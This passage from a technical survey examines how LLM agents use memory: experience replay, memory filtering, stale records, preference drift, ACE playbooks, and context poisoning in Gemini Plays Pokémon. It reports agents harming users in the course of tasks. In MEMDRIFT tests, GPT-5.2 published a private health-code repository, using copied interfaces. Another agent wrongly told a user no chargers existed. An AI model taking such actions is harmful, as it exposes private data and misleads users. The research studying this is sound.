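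Access to the raw trajectories made the largest difference. In a text classification experiment, the median candidate scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read them, 34.9% when it had summaries instead, and 34.6% when it had neither. The summaries evidently left out the details that explained the failures.

On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the search produced a scaffold that scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. Scaffolds written by people scored from 58.0% to 81.8% with the same model, although Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the highest score from the published code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search reached 37.6%, and the best scaffold written by people scored 35.5%. Both searches started from strong scaffolds written by people and used all 89 tasks for the final test, so the 2.1-point lead with Haiku, equal to less than two tasks, is weak evidence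 that the new scaffold is better.

The gains on held-out tasks were modest. The best scaffold for text classification averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for ACE, which a later section covers. In mathematics, a scaffold that retrieves solved examples improved results on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Most of that gain came from retrieval itself, since an ordinary keyword search for examples scored only 1.3 points lower.

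As with LEGO-Prover and TroVE, a fair comparison has to give each method the same compute, because an agent could use the calls needed to test 60 scaffolds to retry its tasks or revise its answers instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) makes this comparison. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the finding that scaffold search doesn't consistently beat these simpler methods when the compute used for the search is counted. That compute matters less if people use the resulting scaffold for a long time, but then the scaffold has to work on new tasks. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites evidence that gains on held-out tasks have been limited.

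*TTHE* (2026) reports much larger gains from changing the scaffold during the test itself. On BIRD, a database question benchmark, MiMo V2.5 went from 32% with a fixed scaffold to 52%, and Kimi K2.5 from 28% to 48%. Voting over repeated runs of the fixed scaffold did not match these gains, though the two methods didn't use exactly the same amount of computation. The low starting scores also left a lot of room for improvement. *MemoHarness* (2026) found that scaffold search helped most on long, multi-step tasks and much less on short programming problems that the model could mostly solve already.

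*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) points out that search methods are hard to compare because researchers have used different starting scaffolds, budgets and scoring rules. They can all still choose the best scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another. *HarnessFlow* (2026) does this, but the DGM's SWE-bench result and the TerminalBench-2 result did not.

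## Agents that copy their own past runs: the experience-following study

With a scaffold search or a tool library, the agent writes something new for later use. A simpler kind of memory keeps the old runs and puts those most similar to a new task into the context as worked examples. In the notation of the first section, the agent keeps $E$ and leaves $L$ empty. No model rewrites the records, but an accurate record may still contain the agent's mistakes.

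Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents as memories of this kind grew over one or two thousand tasks. They found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. This helps the agent when the stored output was right and harms the agent when that output was wrong.

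### Three agents and two measures of similarity

| Agent | What it does | Tasks | Starting records | Records shown per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
| AgentDriver | Predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identifies the type of network attack from data about internet traffic | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

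Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores themselves are history.

Input similarity measures how close the new task is to a stored one. For EHRAgent, this is the cosine similarity between the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of the two questions:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Output similarity measures how close the agent's new output is to the stored one. For EHRAgent, Xiong and colleagues used a program that detects plagiarism in code. For AgentDriver, they used $e^{-\|v_1 - v_2\|^2}$, which is 1 for two identical paths and falls to 0.37 when the paths are a distance of 1 apart. (The paper's appendix describes $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the predicted path and the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying. The main text describes a comparison with the retrieved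 record.)

As the agents added records, output similarity rose along with input similarity. This alone is weak evidence of copying, because the researchers plotted running averages over all tasks so far, and two averages that both rise over time will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, which an agent could reach without copying.

Experiments that change the records give better evidence. For AgentDriver, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths in them with the correct ones. Performance with the two versions differed immediately, and the gap widened over time for agents that stored everything or filtered loosely. In another test, the researchers added random errors to the starting records and prevented the agent from adding new ones. Its success rate dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

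Newer models also copy from their records. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that ran on DeepSeek v4.1-flash and Kimi K2.7. One entry in its store contained an outdated setting for simulating how a molecule binds to a protein. The agent reproduced that setting until the researchers corrected the entry, which was the only change needed.

### How an error spreads

Error propagation builds up when the agent copies a mistake from a past run and the scaffold stores the new run. The store then holds two records of the same mistake, so a later task is more likely to retrieve one of them.

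A simple model gives a sense of how much damage this can do. Suppose each task retrieves one record. The agent makes a mistake with probability $a$ if the record is right and $b$ if it is wrong. If the scaffold stores every run, the share of wrong records settles at the level $e$ where new runs are wrong just as often as old ones:

$$e = a(1 - e) + be, \quad \text{so} \quad e = \frac{a}{1 - b + a}$$

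With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, this comes to 33%. An agent that ignored its records would be wrong 10% of the time, so copying more than triples the error rate. A filter that keeps out all the wrong runs returns the rate to 10%, and one that catches half of them lowers it to about 16%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Real retrieval favours similar records instead of picking at random, so errors would probably concentrate in certain kinds of task.

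### Storing everything and storing selectively

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records. The first adds nothing to the starting records, and the second adds every run. The third, which they call coarse, adds runs that a language model judges successful. The fourth, the strict rule, checks the output against the known answer as a substitute for human review. The table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets. The last two rows combine the strict rule with deletion.

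| Rule | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict, deleting by track record | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
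| Strict, combined deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

On patient records, the agent with 248 records scored 42.9% and the one with 1,012 records scored 39%. Secondary accounts sometimes mix these two rows and report 39% with 248 records.

On the first two tasks, agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing. On network attacks, the results of the four rules for adding records differed by little more than chance could explain.

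On patient records, the coarse filter nearly doubled the agent's score compared with adding nothing, even though many of the added records were wrong. The agent answered about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly but added 1,781 records, so at least 58% of those records were wrong. In driving, the agent did worse with the same approach than when it added nothing. An agent that judges its own runs may therefore end up with a harmful memory, and its developers wouldn't know unless they compared its performance with what it achieves using only the starting records.

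The strict filter did best throughout, but it needs the correct answer to each task after the agent attempts it. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to check thousands of runs.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested a rule that admits a new record only if it agrees with most of the existing ones. The rule made every model worse. Once most of the store is false, the rule admits more false records and rejects corrections.

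### Correct records that mislead

A record can pass the strict filter and still be a bad example. Suppose a clinician asks how many patients a ward admitted in March, and the agent's program counts the rows in the admissions table. Nobody was admitted twice that month, so the answer is right and the scaffold stores the program. The next question is about the whole year, when many patients were readmitted. The agent copies the program and counts those patients more than once.

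Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for records that resemble a task but don't help with it. In the conference version of the paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) include some "seemingly correct" runs in this category. The strict check may also let through some wrong answers, because for patient records it looks for the correct answer anywhere in the agent's output. For example, if the correct answer is 2, an output of 12 contains it.

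Later tasks can expose such a record. The researchers' deletion rule follows each record's track record, meaning the scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ of the $k$ tasks that retrieved it. For patient records, the scaffold deletes it once it has been used at least five times and

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j \leq 0.7$$

If the program for counting admissions was used in five tasks and two succeeded, its average is 0.4 and it is deleted. The agents had followed the deleted records less closely than the remaining ones, although the tasks were about equally similar in both cases.

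The rule can also delete good records. EHRAgent retrieves four records at a time, and all four get the same score, so a bad record can lower the score of a sound one retrieved with it. A threshold of 0.7 is high for an agent that succeeds on about 40% of its tasks, and the rule may delete records just because they apply to hard questions.

A second rule deletes records that the agent hasn't used recently, and combined deletion applies both rules. The published formula multiplies the two conditions, which would delete a record only if it met both. But combined deletion left a smaller store than either rule alone in every case, which suggests that meeting one condition was enough. On patient records, combined deletion removed three-quarters of the store and raised the score by four points.

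How well deletion works depends on how accurate the scores are. When the coarse judge supplied the scores, deleting by track record lowered the result on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### Records that go out of date

A record can also be correct and useful for months, then become outdated when conditions change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (*TEPA*, 2026) tested this by changing which tool a task required partway through a series of 160 tasks. During this reversal, the success rate was 0.21 with an append-only memory, which keeps every record available for retrieval, and 0.31 with no memory.

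Overwriting old records didn't help. A memory that kept only the latest successful tool for each kind of task also scored 0.21. The outdated record led the agent to use the outdated tool, which failed, so there was never a new success to overwrite the record. The wrong note about CSV files in the first section persisted for a similar reason.

Zhou and colleagues propose TEPA, a system that gives each record a key for its subject and a value for its content. TEPA counts how often new evidence under the same key contradicts the value. After enough conflicts it revokes the record, which stays in an archive but can no longer be retrieved. This raised the success rate during the reversal to 0.95.

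The system has to react to recent evidence rather than to the whole history. With $s$ confirmations and $f$ conflicts, it estimates the probability that a record is still valid as

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

and revokes the record if $q$ falls below 0.3. A record with 10 confirmations would need 25 conflicts to get there. A second rule therefore revokes a record when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, which takes only two failures in the last three uses.

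A simple program, not a language model, chose the actions in these tests, so they show what happens to an agent that obeys its records but not how readily a real model does so. Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when memory does more harm than good. If the agent sees the outdated record with probability $\xi$ and follows it with probability $\eta$, the condition is $\xi\eta > b$, where $b$ is the benefit from records that are still current. An agent that sees the outdated record 80% of the time and follows it half the time loses 40 points, so its current records would have to add more than 40 points for the memory to help.

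Evidence from a real model supports this. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), agents navigated an environment with deadly squares using a partly outdated memory of the layout. When GPT-4o trusted this memory, it succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. Without any memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. For all four models tested, checking each entry before use was safer than trusting the memory.

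*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that Hermes, a personal assistant agent that people can use today, kept the old value in 27% to 47% of cases after a user revised something.

### Preferences that reach the wrong task

An agent can apply a memory where it doesn't belong, even if everything in the memory is true and current. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEMDRIFT, a benchmark that tests whether a user's remembered personal preferences affect the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool for work. In one of its 105 scenarios, the memory mentions that the user skims novels. The agent then has to merge a large product catalogue and can set the validation mode to "quick" or "comprehensive".

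Each scenario runs with no memory, with neutral personal memories, and with memories that express a tendency such as impatience or thrift. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that are worse with memory than without it. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was between 0.38 and 0.83 with the biased memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with the neutral ones. The low rates with neutral memories rule out extra text alone as the explanation.

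These rates measure how susceptible the models are in the worst case, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Many of the memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios so that no words overlapped, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

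The problem persisted, at varying rates, when memory software extracted the preferences from conversations. The software often dropped the personal context, so a remark about holidays or reading could reach the agent as a general instruction. The audit of personal assistants found a similar loss in OpenJarvis, which preserved a proposal's scope in only 4% to 11% of cases.

Many real tools have settings that could drift in this way. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. With one of the tools, GPT-5.2 made public a private repository of code subject to health privacy law. The researchers used copies of the tools' interfaces, so no real repository was exposed.

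Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory in MEMDRIFT, where personal life and work are unrelated, but it kept only 61% of the relevant memories in 50 harder cases. For example, a note that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to planning meals, but a filter can recognize this only if it can infer that the user is probably vegetarian.

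### Corrupting trajectories and lessons

MEMDRIFT tests whether changing an agent's memory changes its choices. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran the same kind of test on trajectories and lessons in four existing memory systems. They shuffled the steps within trajectories, emptied the trajectories, or replaced them with ones from unrelated tasks. They damaged lessons by inserting error markers, or replaced them with empty text, strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

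Damaging the trajectories usually lowered the success rate sharply, while damaging the lessons often made little difference. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time. This fell to 47.8% when irrelevant trajectories replaced the human-curated ones, but only to 77.6%, one task fewer out of 134, when symbols replaced the lessons. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps of its own past runs were in the wrong order. On 100 questions that require combining facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones.

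The same pattern appeared in ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, which suggests that the cause isn't just that agents with good examples don't need lessons. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at using websites, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols had little effect. Apparently, having some text in that position helped regardless of its content.

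The result has limits. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, the error markers replace only a few words, so an agent could still follow most of the advice and do just as well. The irrelevant and meaningless lessons are a stronger test. Zhao and colleagues also measured success rates, which can stay the same while the agent works differently. Many of the lessons were vague and left little to corrupt, so the result is evidence about the lessons that current systems write, and only indirectly about whether agents could use better ones.

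On some question-answering tasks, damaging the trajectories hardly changed the score either. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on one set with its memory intact and between 63% and 65% with damaged trajectories, probably because the model could answer from its training.

Lessons sometimes changed what an agent did, often for the worse. In one case, an agent had to list the chargers that an online shop sold from one brand. It typed the search but never submitted it, so it saw unrelated products. One of its lessons covered what to do when search results are missing, so it told the user that there were no such chargers. Without the lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found the chargers.

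Zhao and colleagues sorted failures like this one by cause, but a language model decided which runs had failed, and it may have made mistakes. In one published example, the question is about an order cancelled in 2022. The model rejected an answer about an order from October 2022 and accepted one about an order that, according to another example, was from May 2023.

In MEMDRIFT, a few sentences about a user's habits had a large effect. This is compatible with the finding about lessons because the two experiments measure different things. MEMDRIFT measures single settings in scenarios designed to be sensitive to the memory, while Zhao and colleagues measured success over long tasks, where the agent also sees the results of its own actions. A short text can change a close decision without much effect on the whole task.

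### A memory store as an explanation

An entry in the agent's memory that matches a failure may not have caused it, because the agent may have ignored that entry. In one experiment from *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent received the correct, current value in 55 test episodes and acted on it in only 30. The cause may also be an entry that looks irrelevant, such as a note about reading habits. A log of what the scaffold retrieved narrows the search. The corruption tests suggest that a retrieved trajectory is generally more likely to be the cause than a retrieved lesson.

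As with skills, rerunning the task with the entry changed or removed and everything else the same can test whether the entry caused the failure. The correction in *Magnolia* was a test of this kind. One rerun is rarely enough. Suppose the agent fails 60% of the time with the entry in place, and removing the entry would lower that to 20% if the entry is the cause but leave it at 60% if it isn't. The chance of success without the entry is then 80% in the first case and 40% in the second, so one success only doubles the odds that the entry was the cause, while three in a row multiply them by eight.

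The scaffold may have already deleted a record that is confirmed as the cause of an error. Runs that copied the record can still be in the store, and each looks like independent support for the same mistake. Finding and repairing them requires the provenance links described in a later section on rollback.

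## ACE: an instruction file that the agent edits after each task

The corruption tests in the previous section suggest that many of the lessons agents write barely help them. Two systems from 2025, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), provide the strongest case for such lessons. Both keep their lessons in one file and put the file into the context for every task. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites the whole file each time, while in ACE it adds separate entries.

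### Dynamic Cheatsheet

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model solves a series of problems while keeping a sheet of strategies and code snippets. After each problem, the model receives the old sheet and its own answer, then writes a complete new sheet. It isn't told whether the answer was right, so it has to judge that itself. In a second version, the model first looks up the three most similar earlier problems and its answers to them, then updates the sheet before solving the new problem.

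The largest gain came in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with Dynamic Cheatsheet's instructions but an empty sheet, and 99% with the system's second version. Early in the series, the model wrote a Python program that tries every combination, and it reused roughly the same program after that. Reuse works unusually well here because one program solves every puzzle.

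Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose only from 12% to 14% on the same puzzles. It kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so it had no program to save. The second version did not improve GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which was 57.1% with and without the sheet. The questions cover many topics, and Suzgun and colleagues found that earlier answers sometimes confused the model.

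Some of the other gains came more from the instructions than from the sheet. On 133 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 6.7% with a plain prompt to 40.6% with the second version. But it scored 30.1% with the instructions and an empty sheet, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from the instructions, which people wrote.

### How a rewrite can erase the file

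When a model rewrites a whole file, it has to reproduce everything that should be kept. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead. Because the new file replaces the old one, that content is lost and only the remark remains.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case, which they call context collapse. (This is a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as those for music, payments and files.

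| Point in the run | Length of the sheet (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 0 | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the sheet shrank from the length of a long essay to about a paragraph. It was still useful after sixty rewrites, and the next one removed over 99% of its length. The calculation in the first section assumes that each rewrite loses 2% of the details, so it doesn't describe this kind of failure.

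This is a single instance, and the ACE paper doesn't estimate how often collapse happens. The drop below the no-memory baseline may be partly chance, since there is no obvious reason for an agent with a nearly empty sheet to do much worse than one with no sheet. The difference is 11 tasks if the test used AppWorld's usual 168, which would fit these percentages. Dynamic Cheatsheet also improved results in the paper's main AppWorld comparison, so collapse doesn't ruin every run.

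### One edit in ACE

ACE's instruction file, called a playbook, consists of entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often ACE has marked it helpful or harmful. ACE splits the work between three roles, and the main experiments used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three.

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context and points out which entries helped or misled it.
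2. The Reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, such as error messages, test results or the correct answer. It works out what went wrong, states a lesson, and tags the entries used as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The Curator compares the lesson with the playbook and proposes entries for whatever is missing.
4. An ordinary program adds the new entries and updates the counters. It also compares the entries' embeddings and merges those that are nearly the same, either after every edit or only when the playbook gets too long.

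The prompts for the AppWorld experiments contain a worked example. The agent has to find how much money the user has sent to roommates this year. It looks for words such as "rent" in the descriptions of payments and arrives at 79, when the right total is 1,068. The Reflector concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. The Curator then returns an edit with three fields:

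| Field | Value in this edit |
|---|---|
| Operation | ADD |
| Part of the playbook | Strategies and firm rules |
| Text of the entry | Begins "Always resolve identities from the correct source app" |

The full entry also includes the name of the contacts app and a warning against guessing from payment descriptions. The program gives the entry an identifier and sets up its counters, and the Generator receives it on the next task.

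In the notation of the first section, the two systems update their lessons as follows, leaving out ACE's removal of duplicates:

$$\text{Dynamic Cheatsheet:} \quad L_t = U(L_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

$$\text{ACE:} \quad L_t = L_{t-1} \cup \Delta_t, \quad \text{where } \Delta_t = U(L_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

In ACE, the model writes only the addition $\Delta_t$, so the earlier entries stay unchanged even if its output is very short or empty. But the Curator also can't correct or delete wrong entries, because its published prompts include only the ADD operation. A wrong entry goes away only if the merging or pruning step removes it.

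Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on AppWorld with and without separate edits. The average score on the standard test set was 53.3% for the agent alone, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3% when it made separate edits. By this measure, about four-fifths of ACE's gain came from making separate edits.

### Results with and without correct answers

The two finance benchmarks are FiNER, where the model labels each figure in company filings with one of 139 types, and Formula, where it answers questions that require financial calculations. ACE either built its playbook on separate training tasks before the test or updated it during the test, learning from each question only after answering it. All scores are percentages for DeepSeek-V3.1, and the AppWorld scores average four measures across its standard and harder test sets.

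| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE built beforehand, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE built beforehand, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE updated during the test, with correct answers | not reported | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE updated during the test, without them | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with correct answers | not reported | 74.2 | 69.5 |
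| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without them | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

The paper's headline figure for updating during the AppWorld test, 59.5%, is for an agent that started with a playbook built on training tasks. The 56.1% in the table is for an agent that started without one, and is probably the fairer comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Using 56.1% reduces ACE's lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

ACE also did better than GEPA, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites and tests an entire prompt. GEPA reached 46.4% on AppWorld, 73.5% on FiNER and 71.5% on Formula. Zhang and colleagues also mention CUGA, an IBM agent built by people, which averaged 60.3% on AppWorld using GPT-4.1. That is close to ACE's 59.4%, but the models differ, and Zhang and colleagues call it only a rough reference. None of these comparisons tests ACE against a playbook written by someone who knows the apps.

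Separate edits also take less time and money to produce. On FiNER, updating the file during the test took an hour and a half and cost $2.90 with ACE, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. But a long playbook makes each later task more expensive. An AppWorld task used more than twice as many input tokens with ACE as without it. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and with GPT-5.1 this discount cut the bill for ACE's input by 82.6%. An agent without a playbook can also get the discount on its repeated text, so the discount doesn't remove the whole extra cost.

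### When the feedback is unreliable

ACE hardly needed correct answers on AppWorld, where the agent's code produces error messages and visible results. On FiNER, a wrong label produces no such feedback, and updating during the test without correct answers lowered ACE's score from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that misleading signals can pollute the playbook in such cases. The Formula result is harder to explain, because ACE gained 11 points there without correct answers. Perhaps a model can check a calculation more easily than a choice among FiNER's 139 similar labels.

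ACE may work better under these conditions with a stronger model. With GPT-5.1, it raised the FiNER score from 73.5% to 75.2%, though Dynamic Cheatsheet still lowered the score to 70.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE with bad feedback by replacing the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice. When this happened on every fifth step, ACE scored 76.1% on FiNER, only 2.2 points below its normal result. With harmful advice on every step, it scored 66.7%, below the 70.7% it scored without a playbook. So ACE can tolerate a good deal of bad advice mixed with good advice. The test doesn't cover a Reflector that usually gives good advice but keeps making the same mistake.

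### Longer streams

Several papers from 2026 test whether separate edits keep a playbook useful as it grows. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an add-only version of ACE for 1,000 steps on FiNER. The playbook grew steadily to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, with no sudden loss of content. Accuracy on separate validation questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps, then fell to 6.85%.

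Most of the final failures had little to do with finance. In 72% of the validation samples, up from 18% at step 150, the agent gave no answer that the grading program could find. In many others, it returned the wrong number of labels. Although every entry had been preserved, the agent evidently couldn't always use them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant and competing rules had made the task's own instructions harder to follow.

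A length limit might have prevented much of this. In the original ACE experiments on FiNER, playbooks limited to 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens all scored between 78.3% and 78.6%. At least on this benchmark, the result suggests that pruning does little harm, which weakens the ACE paper's argument that models do better with long and detailed playbooks.

Nguyen and colleagues' own system, REPAIR, lets the Curator revise, merge and delete entries as well as add them. It also shows the Reflector similar past failures that a program has confirmed by checking answers against the correct ones, because adding a lesson often didn't stop a mistake from recurring. In a run of 500 Formula tasks, 81% of the 142 failures resembled at least one later failure. REPAIR scored 80.5% on Formula and 59.7% on FiNER, which were 10.5 and 6.1 points above add-only ACE.

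Other successors change what goes into the file. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks, because a rule that helps with one family may hurt another. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the agent revise both the context and its procedure for building it. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts, but training accuracy doesn't measure how well lessons last.

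Even when the playbook is stable, the work an agent produces from it can get worse. In an experiment from *SpecForge* (2026), an agent used ACE's playbook to write descriptions of how parts of a program behave. After each update, it rewrote all the descriptions, including those that were already correct. One rewrite lowered the overall score from 0.670 to 0.604, and two descriptions that had been fully correct fell to 50% and 75%. The agent spent most of the next two rounds recovering.

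*Useful Memories Become Faulty* (Zhang et al.) reports an independent comparison in which ACE ran without access to correct answers. In six of seven combinations of model and benchmark, at least one method that kept trajectories in the context beat ACE.

### The same procedure, different playbooks

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough independent test of whether ACE would produce an equally good playbook a second time. The researchers ran ACE on AppWorld, ALFWorld and the shopping benchmark WebShop, using three open models from 2026 that were all much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1. They built three playbooks in each of 11 settings, usually changing only the order of the training tasks and the randomness of the model's output.

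In one setting, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks. In another, a playbook raised the score from 74.9 to 97.5. The worst playbook lowered the score by 69.6 points. Counting only the first playbook in each setting, five raised the score, two made little difference and four lowered it. The ACE paper doesn't report how much its main results vary between separately built playbooks, so its scores may partly reflect good runs. The larger model may also have written more reliable lessons.

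ACE's counters often failed to expose bad entries, which was their purpose. One harmful group of AppWorld entries included a rule that the agent should always give a non-empty answer when it reports a task as complete. Many tasks, such as sending a payment, require no answer. With rules like this in the playbook, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of such tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector tagged the rule helpful 123 times and never tagged it harmful. It had seen only whether each task passed or failed. When it could see which individual tests had failed, it wrote no such rule.

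ACE's original AppWorld prompt already covered this case with a human-written instruction to leave out the answer when the task doesn't ask for one. REPAIR's deletion step probably wouldn't remove the rule either, because it is limited to entries whose harmful tags clearly outnumber their helpful ones.

Pham and colleagues therefore measure the effect of entries instead of asking the model. They sort a playbook into eight blocks of related entries and, on each practice task, include or leave out every block at random. The effect of block $j$ is the difference in average success:

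$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[\text{success} \mid j \text{ included}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{success} \mid j \text{ left out}]$$

Chance decides which tasks include the block, so tasks with it aren't systematically harder or easier than tasks without it. The method tests blocks because the effects of single entries are too small to detect. For tasks that an agent passes about half the time, the standard error of $\theta_j$ after $n$ practice runs is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points after 400 runs. Reducing it to half a point would take 40,000 runs.

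The method keeps the blocks that seem to help, repeats the process for several playbooks, and then compares the shortened playbooks, the full ones and no playbook on fresh practice tasks. Across ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, the agents averaged 66.9 with the option that did best in this comparison, 55.5 with the full playbook and 54.1 with none. The full playbook therefore added only 1.4 points. When the agent itself chose which lessons to keep, the average was 53.8.

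This selection requires several playbooks and many practice tasks whose outcomes a program can check. A coding team with a good test suite could probably provide these. For tasks like FiNER, someone would first have to supply the correct labels.

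## Gemini Plays Pokémon: notes and summaries over one long game

ACE adds to its playbook between tasks. If a single task is too long for the context, an agent also has to rely on its own notes during it. An extreme example is Gemini Plays Pokémon, an agent that plays Pokémon games with Google's Gemini models. Joel Zhang, a developer who doesn't work for Google, built it and streamed its play live. It began with Pokémon Blue, in which the player explores towns and mazes, solves puzzles and trains a team of creatures for battles. Its second run through the game used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, and took 406.5 hours, about half as long as the first, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

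### What the agent keeps in its context

Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, so the scaffold extracts information from the game's memory and gives it to Gemini as text. Gemini then chooses which buttons to press. Its context also contains several records of earlier play.

| Record | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recent actions | The scaffold | Every turn |
| Summary of recent actions, which replaces them | Gemini | Every 100 turns |
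| Compressed version of the existing summaries | Gemini | Every 1,000 turns |
| Three main goals and several further plans | Gemini | During play |
| Criticism of the agent's play | A second instance of Gemini | Every 25 turns |
| Map of the places explored so far | The scaffold | When the agent explores somewhere new |

The agent can also call two helper tools, which are instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro with more specialized prompts. One plans routes and the other solves boulder-pushing puzzles. Zhang added the boulder tool after the agent had solved two of the four puzzles in one dungeon by itself and was making slow progress on the others. Gemini wrote most of both prompts, but Zhang decided which tools to add. On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he explains that he occasionally intervened during the first run to improve the agent's general decision-making. He kept the scaffold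 fixed for the second run.

Summarizing in two stages limits how often the model rewrites old material. By turn 10,000, Gemini has summarized the opening of the game once and compressed that summary ten times. If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability 0.98, as in the illustration in the first section, the detail survives with probability

$$0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$$

If the model rewrote a single running summary every 100 turns, it would make 100 rewrites, and the probability would be about 0.13. However, a summary can preserve a false statement just as well as a true one.

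### The search for tea

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine and bring it to him. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini apparently confused the versions. It spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

Google uses the term context poisoning for severe cases of this kind, where misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and can take a very long time to remove. Google describes the search for tea only briefly, but the scaffold's design makes it easy to see how such a belief could last:

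1. Gemini writes "find the TEA" as a goal.
2. The agent searches a building and finds nothing. The tea could be somewhere else, so it continues.
3. After 100 turns, Gemini replaces the record of these actions with a summary, which describes the search as the current task.
4. On the next turn, Gemini reads both the goal and the summary. They seem to support each other, although both come from the same guess.
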